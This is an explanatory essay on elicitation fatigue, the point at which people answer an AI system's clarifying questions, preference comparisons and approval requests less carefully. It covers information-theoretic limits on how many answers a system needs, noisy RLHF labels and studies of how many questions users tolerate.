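# Elicitation fatigue: how many questions an AI system can ask before the answers lose their value

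## What do AI systems ask of people, and how can the answers fail?

Elicitation fatigue occurs when people become less willing to answer, or answer less carefully, as requests accumulate, whatever the cause. Survey researchers, hospital staff and designers of security warnings all dealt with it before AI assistants existed. It matters for interactive alignment, which means fitting an AI system's behaviour to what people want by asking them, during training or use, and learning from their answers. This works only as long as people read the requests and answer with some care, and each request uses up a little of their attention.

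Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book her a flight to London for a conference. The assistant asks which day she has to be there. This is a clarifying question, which asks for a missing fact or preference before the system acts. The assistant then asks whether she would rather take a direct flight at six in the morning or a cheaper one at noon with a change in Amsterdam. This is a preference comparison, which asks a person to say which of two options is better. Once she has picked, the assistant asks whether it may charge £240 to her card. This is an approval request, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action that the system proposes. If the developer had limited the assistant to three requests per booking, it would now have used up its query budget, the number of requests a system may make of a person in a task, a day or a training run.

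The budget needs a rule for which requests count against it. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) cap only discretionary requests, exempting logins and any confirmation that the task's rules require. A message counts once even if it contains several questions, and an agent that reaches the cap has to continue with what it knows. Under those rules the payment approval might not count, but it takes the same attention from the traveller either way, which is a reason to count every request.

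Real sessions contain the same mixture. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work in a sample of half a million completed turns. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval in 11%. Another 21% of stops were for diagnostic information or test results and 12% were for missing credentials or access, which are similar to clarifying questions. Claude classified the stops, and the figures cover one product that people use mostly for programming. People probably see more approval requests than the 11% suggests, because the product also requires them to approve each action by default.

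### Why systems ask, and where the answers go

The traveller's instruction was underspecified. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not settle which sequence of actions the user wants. The same sentence can therefore be complete in one setting and underspecified in another. For example, an assistant with access to her calendar would not need to ask about the day.

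Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use almost the same example, "book a flight to London", and argue that no model, however capable, can fill in the missing budget or departure time without outside input. That is a little strong, since in their own illustration an agent guesses a user's tastes, with some probability, from past flights. But a wrong guess has consequences. *Value of Information* says the agent should decide at every turn whether to clarify or commit, based on how ambiguous the request is, how bad a wrong action would be and how much effort the question demands of the user. Checking the date of a non-refundable ticket is worth a question, while checking whether the user prefers a window or an aisle seat may not be.

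Current AI systems are poor at deciding when to ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies research agents by whether they ask about missing information, state an assumption and go ahead, or fail to notice the gap. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but otherwise overwhelmingly answer it directly. Telling them to ask does not fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

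The system uses the traveller's replies only for her booking, but other answers go into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning chat models, developers collect many preference comparisons, fit a second model that predicts which output people will prefer, and train the first model to do well by those predictions. Li and colleagues instead use replies to clarifying questions. Their method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, so a careless reply would make a good question look bad. Carelessness during a booking spoils one trip, but careless training answers can shape a model that many other people use.

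### How answers fail

Suppose the traveller has already dealt with eleven requests that afternoon and the assistant makes a twelfth. She may close the window, or skip the question and let the assistant decide. She may satisfice, which means giving an answer good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. For example, she may take the first itinerary because it looks all right and never read the second. She may agree by reflex, pressing "yes" on the payment screen without noticing that the return date is wrong. Or she may read everything, think about it and still not know, because the assistant asks whether she needs a fare that is "flexible within the booking class" and she has no idea what difference that would make.

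When a person leaves or skips a question, the system's records have a gap. In the other cases, they contain an answer that looks like any other. Reflex agreement is the clearest example of a careless answer, which is one a person gives without regard to what the question says. Careless answers are not always wrong. The answer error rate is the share of answers that do not match what the person wants or knows. Someone who approves everything will have a very low error rate if nearly all the proposals are harmless, but will also approve any harmful one.

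Answers from people who lack the relevant information are a different problem, because more care would not improve them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an example from coding agents, whose approval prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. An attentive user seeing that prompt for the first time has no more information than an exhausted one.

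### Four causes that look alike

Someone who could have answered well may fail to do so for at least four reasons. She may be tired. She may have habituated, meaning that her response to a repeated stimulus has weakened. She may have reasonably concluded that this sort of request rarely matters. Or the request may annoy her, most likely because it came at a bad moment.

All of these can produce the same quick "yes". Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The study warns against mistaking repeated approval for growing trust. Anthropic's experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new ones, and the company leans towards trust as the explanation, though click logs are consistent with either growing trust or declining care.

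Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, use a model from economics in which people weigh the mental effort of taking in information against the better decision it would allow. When the effort increases, they take in less and rely more on what they already believed. Tiredness increases the effort of reading a request, and a long run of pointless requests lowers the expected benefit of reading the next one. Both push people towards whatever answer was right last time, which for an approval request is usually "yes".

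To separate the causes, an observer has to change one thing at a time and see whether people answer carefully again. The table lists the expected results.

| Cause | After a rest | Same request, new look | Fewer pointless requests | Same request, better moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Care returns | No change | Helps only by saving effort | Helps only if she has rested by then |
| Habituation | Care returns, because the repetition has stopped | Care returns | Helps if repetition falls | No change |
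| Reasonable judgment | No change | Brief effect, until she learns that nothing else is different | Care returns once she notices | Little change |
| Annoyance | Little change if the timing stays bad | No change | Some relief | Care returns |

The effect of tiredness on judgment is surprisingly hard to detect, although people often use it to explain poor answers. Andersson and colleagues tested for it among nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs medical attention. For part of the afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and callers reach them in an essentially random order. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for the afternoon nurses. If sustained effort impaired judgment, the morning nurses should have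 relied more on their own usual rating and rated cases as more urgent to be safe. The study found neither effect, and comparing calls before and after a break gave the same result. In each of the main tests, the data favoured no effect over the predicted one by more than 22 to 1.

This result does not rule out fatigue in other settings. Nurses know that any call could be serious, and tired people might well keep up their effort for such work but put less into answering a permission prompt. Still, this was a large, preregistered test in a job that is both hard and repetitive, and it should make us slower to blame fatigue for every lapse. In the researchers' pilot data, ratings varied with the time of day in a way that could pass for fatigue, but the mix of patients may also change over the day. Anyone studying an AI assistant's logs could face the same problem, because people may bring it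 different tasks in the evening.

For habituation the useful test is a change in the stimulus. The standard definition, which the review *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes tiredness of the senses or muscles, and the review adds that responses recover with time. So a rest cannot tell habituation from tiredness, but novelty can. In an experiment that *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes, rats could switch on a light at the front of a chamber, and did so less and less over half an hour. Then their responses began to switch on a light at the rear instead, and responding rose above its starting level. Worn-out muscles would not have recovered because a lamp moved. (The rats were working for the light, whereas a user is trying to get past a prompt, so only the logic of the test carries over.)

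The case that ignoring warnings can be a reasonable judgment comes from computer security. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are neither lazy nor ignorant, because following it burdens them more than the attacks do. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time, a precaution that takes everyone more than about one second a day wastes more time than it saves. People also have a limited "effort budget", and once they have used it up they can take on new advice only by dropping some of the old. This argument shows that ignoring the advice would be sensible, but not that users ignored it for that reason. Testing that would take an experiment that kept the warnings looking the same and changed how often they were true. Some people do report a judgment like this, such as a clinician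 in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* who said that staff did not rely on their ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

Annoyance depends on the moment and the person. Another clinician in those interviews dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. In *EgoAsk* (2026), where people taught a household robot about their belongings, one participant enjoyed chatting while working and felt more interrupted by questions afterwards. Another preferred to answer later, "in a comfortable place". A third wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. No single schedule would have suited all three. Annoyance can also rise without any loss of accuracy, so it needs its own measure. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006)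 recorded annoyance and anxiety separately from errors and completion time in an experiment with 50 people.

Asking people which of the four it is would be unreliable, partly because they use "tiring" to describe more than tiredness. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read pairs of simulated conversations in which the agent had asked the same number of questions, and say which was more tiring for the user. Excluding ties, they picked the conversation whose questions an AI judge had scored as less worth asking about 74% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice barely better than chance. The annotators seem to have used "tiring" to mean something close to "pointless", though two people reading simulated conversations are weak evidence about live users.

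Few studies compare the possible causes in the same data. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) did so with the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept the computer's reminders about recommended care, which is evidence against tiredness from workload. Acceptance did fall as reminders per visit increased, and as a larger share of them repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly launched reminders showed no general decline over the following months, although habituation would predict one. These results suggest that clinicians accepted fewer reminders because many carried little information, but they are not conclusive. Yearly patient counts cannot show whether clinicians were tired at particular times of day. And if clinicians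 had already habituated to reminders of that general kind, acceptance of a new one would have started low and had little room to fall.

The reason a person dismisses requests matters because the remedies differ, and the wrong one can do harm. Rest helps if she is tired, but if she finds the requests pointless, she will dismiss them just as fast the next morning. Making them larger and brighter may get them a second look, but if they are still pointless, she will learn to ignore bright requests too. If she is right that the requests are pointless, the system is at fault and should stop sending them.

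What a system can learn by asking depends on how many answers it gets and how much usable information each one contains. Asking more questions produces more answers until people leave. It may also lower the value of each answer through any of the four causes, and the system will often be unable to tell which answers are affected. Extra questions can fail to help even without fatigue. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested agents on software tasks with a simulated user that could not get tired or bored, and found that an agent's performance often levelled off or declined as it asked more, because the surplus answers brought in irrelevant or unusable material. When the users are people, who can get tired and bored, does asking more yield more usable information or less?

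## How many answers does a system need, and what do careless ones cost it?

In the game of twenty questions, one player uses yes-or-no questions to work out what the other is thinking of. A good question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, whichever answer it gets. The same arithmetic applies to learning what a person wants. Suppose the traveller has one of 1,000 preference profiles, all equally likely as far as the assistant knows, and each a different combination of tastes in price, departure time, airline and so on. A perfect answer to the right question leaves 500 profiles, and a second leaves 250. Ten answers are enough to find the right profile, because ten halvings can tell apart 1,024 profiles, and twenty would be enough for about a million.

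Information theorists measure the information in an answer in bits. A perfect yes-or-no answer supplies one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if one was more likely. Picking out one profile from 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 bits, just under ten. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) points out that a preference comparison between two options also supplies at most one bit, because it has only two possible answers.

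A system that starts with some knowledge of the person needs fewer answers. In the same paper's simulations, one learner started with one demonstration of the behaviour a simulated user wanted, then asked for ten comparisons. A learner without the demonstration needed 30 comparisons to match it in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in moving a robot arm.

### Choosing the questions

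Active learning means choosing the next question by how much information its answer is expected to provide. In the simplest version, the system keeps a probability for every profile. For each candidate question, it adds up the probabilities of the profiles for which the answer would be "yes", then asks the question whose total is closest to one half. It updates the probabilities after each answer.

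How much this saves depends on how bad the alternatives are. Suppose the assistant has to find the most the traveller would pay for a direct flight, which could be anything up to £1,000. It can ask about £500 first, then £250 or £750 depending on her answer, and keep halving the range. Ten perfect answers will find her limit to within £1. If it asks about ten random prices instead, the remaining range will average about £167, and narrowing it to £1 would take about 2,000 questions. Most of those would be wasted, because once the assistant knows that she would pay £300 but not £400, it can already predict her answer for nine random prices out of ten.

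Active learning has almost no advantage over choosing questions at random when every available question splits the profiles about evenly. If each question gets a "yes" from a random half of the 1,000 profiles, ten questions chosen at random leave on average about one wrong profile alongside the right one. After 14 questions, the chance that any wrong profile is left is only about 6%. Active learning's advantage is large only when the typical question has a predictable answer.

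### What an error costs

Halving works only if every answer is right. If 17% of answers are wrong (the next section explains where that figure comes from), the chance of ten right answers in a row is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. In the other 84% of cases, a system that discards half the profiles after every answer will discard the traveller's real one, and no later answer can bring it back.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, make this criticism of methods that treat each answer as a strict constraint. Their alternative keeps every profile and changes only its probability. At a 17% error rate, a system that received a "yes" would multiply the probability of each profile that predicts "yes" by 0.83 and the probability of every other profile by 0.17, then rescale them all to add up to 1.

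The information in a noisy yes-or-no answer is at most

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

and e is the answer error rate. H(e) measures the remaining doubt about whether the answer is right. It is 0 when answers are never wrong and 1 when they are wrong half the time, because the person might as well be tossing a coin. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Dividing the 9.97 bits that the assistant needs by the bits per answer gives a rough lower bound on the number of answers.

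| Answer error rate | Bits per answer | Answers needed for 1,000 profiles, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 17% | 0.34 | 30 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | about 340 |

Raising the error rate from zero to 10% removes almost half the information in the answers, because the system cannot identify which answers are wrong and has to treat all of them as less reliable.

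These bounds are close to what a good procedure can achieve when there are very many possibilities. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives log n / (1 − H(p)) as the number of answers that is both necessary and sufficient, on average, to find a position in a sorted list of n items when each answer is wrong with probability p. With only 1,000 possibilities, a procedure needs noticeably more answers than the bounds suggest. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) quotes a 1974 bound by Burnashev and Zigangirov. Under that bound, about 46 answers on average are enough to find the traveller's price limit to the nearest pound, with 90% confidence, at a 17% error rate. When errors are equally likely in both directions, the most informative question is still the one that splits the current probability in half, as in the noiseless procedure.

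A cruder remedy, used in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), is to ask every question several times and take the majority answer. To be 90% confident of getting all ten of the traveller's answers right, the assistant would have to ask each question nine times, for a total of 90 requests. The method also assumes that errors in repeated answers are independent, which is reasonable for a noisy sensor. But a person asked the same question nine times in a row will probably repeat her first answer, right or wrong, or stop answering.

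Noise also reduces what the system gains by choosing its questions well. With perfect answers, a poor question with a 95% chance of a "no" supplies 0.29 bits, which is 0.71 bits less than a perfectly balanced question. At a 17% error rate, the poor question supplies 0.07 bits and the balanced one 0.34, so the gap falls to 0.27, although the balanced question still supplies several times as much information. This calculation gives every question the same error rate, but in practice people may make the most errors on the questions that active learning picks. Gretta and Price note that, in searches generally, it is much harder to compare a value with the target when the two are close together.

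### When the best question is the hardest to answer

The usual model of this is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score, r, for how much the person values it, and says that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the options are equally good, the person picks each half the time. If A is better by one unit, they pick it 73% of the time, by two units 88%, and by three units 95%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the same formula to train the reward model, which predicts people's preferences. They look for the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

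Under this model, the search for the traveller's price limit gets harder as the prices get closer to it. Suppose that a £20 difference in price is worth one unit to her. She would answer wrongly 38% of the time when asked about a price £10 from her limit. At £1 from her limit, she would be wrong 49% of the time, and each answer would carry less than a thousandth of a bit. The first few halvings of the price range would still take few answers, but the last ones would take thousands each, so a sensible assistant would stop at an estimate of about £340.

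*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), an early robotics paper on this problem, describes a system that generates pairs of driving manoeuvres and asks a person which one they prefer. The system chooses each pair so that the answer should rule out as much as possible of the remaining space of preferences, a method called "volume removal". In simulated driving, it converged on the right preferences faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

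In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in the volume removal rule. A household robot might have to learn how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal would lead it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would split the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

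Volume removal gives its highest possible score to questions from which the robot learns nothing. It scores a question by the average of 1 − P, where P is the probability of the person's answer under each possible set of preferences. With two options, the score cannot exceed one half. It reaches one half whenever the person is equally likely to pick either option whatever her preferences, as happens if the robot shows her the same movement twice. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method had worked in practice only because the optimisation tended to get stuck on other questions before it found such a question.

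Their replacement is information gain, which is the difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average over possible preferences of H(answer | preferences)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the system. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the system knew exactly what the person wanted, which measures how hard the person would find the choice. For two identical movements, both terms are 1 and the gain is zero. If a question splits the possibilities evenly and everyone can answer it with confidence, the gain is 1 − 0, or one bit. For example, asking someone to choose between 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range at the same midpoint as asking about 4.9 and 5.1, but most people could answer it. The system needs no separate rule to spare people hard questions, because an answer they are likely to get wrong gives it little information.

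Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules, information gain and volume removal, with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions. With simulated users, volume removal produced more wrong answers than questions picked at random, and an "about equal" button reduced wrong answers under both rules.

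These are small studies, and the method depends on a model of the person that may be wrong. The second term captures whether two options are hard to tell apart. Unless somebody adds it, the formula has no way to take account of the fact that this is the traveller's twelfth request of the afternoon. (The framework does allow for a cost per question, and how to set one is a matter for a later section.)

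For language models, the evidence on choosing comparisons is mixed. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated answers to each prompt with 30 different models and compared rules for picking the two answers to label. They then fine-tuned a model on the labelled pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. Random pairs raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, while the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain raised it by only 0.016. Two rules that picked pairs with a large predicted gap in quality raised it by 0.127 and 0.120. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

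Melikidze and colleagues offer an explanation close to the one from robotics: a comparison between two similarly strong answers is ambiguous, while a wide gap in quality gives a clearer signal. The reduction in comparisons was much smaller for training a reward model, which needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset. Random pairs did well there, apparently because variety mattered more. A rule that used no labels and assumed that a large model's answer was better than a small model's did best at fine-tuning (0.137) but produced a poor reward model.

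*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) was less encouraging. It tested a method that picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest predicted gap. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, this gave no consistent improvement over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The one clear benefit was that it sometimes kept a small model from losing its general abilities during training. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) also found that none of four selection strategies reliably beat random sampling for labelling hate speech.

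The two language-model studies may disagree because their candidate answers came from different sources. Oh and colleagues drew theirs from the single model they were training, so even the widest gaps in quality may have been modest, whereas the other study's pool of 30 models contains both very good and very bad answers. That would fit the flight-price example, where careful selection helps most if the typical question is a poor one. In both studies, though, other AI models supplied the labels, so neither measured how much effort a person would have needed to make the selected comparisons.

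### Errors that do not average out

Random errors increase the number of answers a system needs, but enough answers will overcome them. If 100 people answer the same question and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time. But if the right answer is "no" and 60 of the 100 say "yes" to everything, the majority will be wrong. Asking a million similar people would only make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

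A low error rate can hide the fact that answers contain no information. Someone who approves every proposal has an error rate of 5% if 95% of the proposals deserve a "yes". The formula then gives 0.71 bits per answer, but her answers contain no information because she would have approved any proposal. The formula fails because all her errors go in one direction.

Careless answers do the most damage when the system treats them as reliable. Suppose the assistant's developers have told it to expect errors in 5% of answers, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". A "yes" is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false, so each "yes" multiplies the odds by 19. The assistant starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the traveller being happy with an overnight layover. It asks her three questions about this, and she presses "yes" each time without reading. Her answers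 carry no information, so the odds should stay the same. Instead, the assistant multiplies them by 19³, or 6,859, and ends up with odds of almost 7 to 1 that she would be happy with the layover.

Suppose instead that the developers assume some answers, say one in five, are a reflexive "yes", and expect the other four to be right 95% of the time. If the statement is true, the chance of a "yes" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96. If it is false, the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. Each "yes" now multiplies the odds by 4, and three of them multiply the odds by 64, which is less than a hundredth of the figure without reflexive answers.

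Even 64 to 1 is too high if careless answers come in runs, as one would expect from someone tired or in a hurry. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that she answers all three questions "yes" by reflex, and otherwise she reads all three. Three yeses then shift the odds by only about 4.4 to 1, barely more than a single "yes" would. More yeses in the same run can never push the shift above 5 to 1, because of the one-in-five chance that she isn't reading any of the questions. A "no" still shifts the odds by the full 19 to 1, since someone agreeing by reflex would not have said it.

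To use these corrections, a system needs an estimate of how often people answer by reflex. It can get one by mixing in questions whose answers the developers already know, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes for people who label training data. But each of these questions uses up one request in the query budget and reveals nothing new about what the person wants.

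Careful answers can also be systematically misleading if the system misunderstands how people choose them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driving game in which each move loses a point, each coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. When one clip of play collects more points but another shows better decisions, people who agree about the aim of the game could still choose differently, depending on whether they judge the points or the decisions. If the learning algorithm assumes they judge one when they judge the other, more answers will not correct the mistake.

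Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people in the assumed rule brought their answers closer to it, as did just rewording the question in some settings. But when participants had to learn a rule and then apply it in a new game, their answers did not conform at all to one of the rules, and the researchers suspect the procedure was too tiring. Training meant to make each answer more useful may have caused elicitation fatigue.

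Some systematic errors do less harm than random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted the labels for a reward model that learns from graded preferences. With systematically shifted labels, average accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. Random labels did more harm. A shift may leave much of the ranking between answers intact, which would still let the model learn which answers are better. A person who agrees with everything, however, gives the model no ranking to learn from.

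### What noisy labels do to trained models

Early experiments in learning from comparisons needed relatively few answers. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip and about 5,500 to train an agent on an Atari game. Datasets for language models are far larger, and a developer cannot check every label.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share at 1.4%, 3.6% and 48% in three public datasets, and at 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of 321,600 comparisons. Taken literally, the 48% figure means that the labels are little better than coin tosses. It seems more likely that these estimates combine carelessness with honest disagreement, particularly since ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, according to the paper.

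Even a 39% error rate would not make a dataset useless. Each answer would carry about 0.035 bits, so if the errors were random and independent, the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF would contain about as much information as 11,000 perfect ones. This is why developers can train useful models on poor labels, though collecting them wastes a lot of people's time.

Researchers usually measure the effect of careless answers on a trained model by reversing some of the labels on purpose. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reversed between 10% and 30% of them. The model trained with ordinary DPO got steadily worse as that share grew.

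Training can recover some of this loss. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a reliability weight, which falls during training when the label strongly contradicts the model's prediction. In extreme cases, the method treats the label as reversed. With this correction, performance did not fall as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was better than that of ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

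*RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar gain from real annotations. Reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a trained model disagreed with raised the win rate of a model trained on the result from 51.0% to 55.7% against a common starting model. For a dataset of summaries, reversing 20% of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. Many of the reversed labels were presumably mistakes, but the procedure will also reverse labels from people with unusual tastes, and the average win rate does not show how often that happened.

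Such corrections cannot reliably find every reversed label. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, then under the Bradley–Terry model even the best possible detector, given the true scores, will misjudge it with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the difference between the two options' scores. For a difference of one unit, that is 27%. Luo and colleagues prove that recovering every reversed label from single annotations requires the differences to grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons, the options in each would have to be so far apart that an attentive person would pick the worse one only about once in 10,000 times. Careless answers to obvious questions are therefore easier to catch than those on close calls, which look like ordinary differences of opinion.

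Reversing labels at random also ignores the possibility that people's errors have a pattern. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in two datasets where the same person had rated very similar material more than once. On a 100-point scale, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and zero to a reworded version of it.

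Annotators who contradicted themselves less rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. They may be right, but consistency is an imperfect sign of care. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to contradict herself, and someone who clicked "100" every time without reading would look like the most reliable annotator.

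Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings arise mainly because many annotators have no settled opinion, rather than because they are inattentive. They report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Of 44 cases in which someone had given different ratings to an identical exchange, they attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference and only four to apparent confusion about the task, including one in which the annotator seemed not to have read the answer properly. This sorting relied on judgments about what content people could plausibly have views on, and a rushed annotator might also rate a greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next. If they are right, more careful reading would fix only a small part of the problem.

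There is little direct evidence about fatigue among annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's condition during a session may systematically distort the labels, and that the distortion may carry over into the trained model. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at first, and between 1.7 and 1.9 times by the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three. Runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch onwards, just as agreement was falling fastest.

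Inattentive labelling would produce this pattern, but so could later texts that happened to resemble one another. Similar texts would lead to longer runs of the same label, and standard measures of agreement tend to fall when one label dominates. The study also covered three people and did not measure the effect on a trained model. A more direct test would give annotators the same comparisons in different orders, train one model on answers from the start of their sessions and another on answers from the end, and see which model people preferred.

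## How many questions will people answer before they stop?

At a 17% error rate, an assistant needs at least 30 yes-or-no answers to find the traveller's profile among 1,000. To estimate whether people would answer that many, researchers can ask them how many questions they would put up with (their stated tolerance), count the questions they answer before stopping, or ask how satisfied they were afterwards. These measures often disagree, and none shows how carefully people answered.

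### Eleven questions per product

The most direct evidence, and the source of the 17% figure, is a product search experiment by Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), reported in *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems*. They recruited 53 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant chose a familiar category of Amazon products and read the title and description of one product, which the system had picked at random. The system then hid the description and asked whether particular words, such as "rosewood", were relevant to the product. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and could stop at any time. After each answer, they saw the next question and pictures of the sixteen products that the system now ranked highest. The system chose its questions by the halving rule from the previous section.

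Over 1,025 searches, participants answered an average of 11.4 questions per product. The median was 7 and the range was 2 to 48. About 70% of searches took between 4 and 12 questions. The median time per answer was five seconds. In a questionnaire at the end, 98% said the questions were easy, and about half said they were willing to answer 6 to 10 questions to find a product. 77% said they stopped because they had found the product, 14% because they were tired of answering, and 7% because the questions were irrelevant.

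The paper concludes that people will answer about 11 questions "but not many more than that", but the data don't support the claim about "not many more". If someone stops after seven questions because her product has appeared, her limit is at least seven, but it could be twelve or fifty. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and most of the observations in the paper were. The paper doesn't report how many questions the tired participants had answered, which would be more useful to know. The median may also reflect the size of the catalogue as much as participants' patience, since seven questions that each halved the options would reduce 2,048 products to the sixteen on the screen.

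The 14% fatigue figure is also less reliable than it seems. Participants gave their reasons in the final questionnaire, not after every search, so the figure represents only seven or eight people.

The 53 participants did 1,025 searches, or about 19 each on average. At 11.4 questions per search, each person answered roughly 220 questions in total. The count started again with each new product, so a limit per task is different from a limit per day, and the experiment only measured questions per task.

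### What the wrong answers mean

Zou and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contradicted the product's description. By that standard, 17.3% of answers were wrong, and another 9.6% were "not sure". The share of wrong answers fluctuated during a search but did not clearly rise.

This is only weak evidence that people stay careful. Those who tire can leave, so the answers to question 30 come from people who were unusually patient or whose product was hard to find. The question count also restarts with every product, so the first answer in someone's nineteenth search counted as a first answer, even though she might have given 200 already. A better test would compare each person's early and late searches.

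Most of the errors probably had little to do with fatigue. People answered a small group of questions wrong almost every time, which suggests that they did not understand those questions or could not remember the relevant detail. An earlier study by the same group, *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), found that only 1.5% of answers were wrong. Before each search, its 21 participants saw the key terms extracted from the product's reviews as well as the description. The questions were about terms like these, so participants had a much better chance of knowing the answers.

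The 17% figure also leaves out some of the most careless people, whom a public assistant has to deal with. Zou and colleagues hired only workers with a strong record, and excluded anyone who spent less than three seconds reading the product information or whose answers were right only about half the time. The effect of the pay is less clear. A flat $2.50 rewards people for finishing quickly, but fear of losing it may also have kept them answering. None of the workers were looking for something they actually wanted to buy.

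### When the system believes the wrong answers

The experiment was also unrealistic because the system replaced participants' wrong answers with the right ones. This guaranteed steady progress, which no real assistant can guarantee because it does not know the right answers.

A longer version of the paper, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), adds a second condition in which the system assumed people's answers were correct. Here 48 participants did 1,833 searches.

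| | System used the correct answers | System used people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product | Mean 11.4, median 7 | Mean 21, median 14 |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
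| Would use it in future | 61% | 40% |

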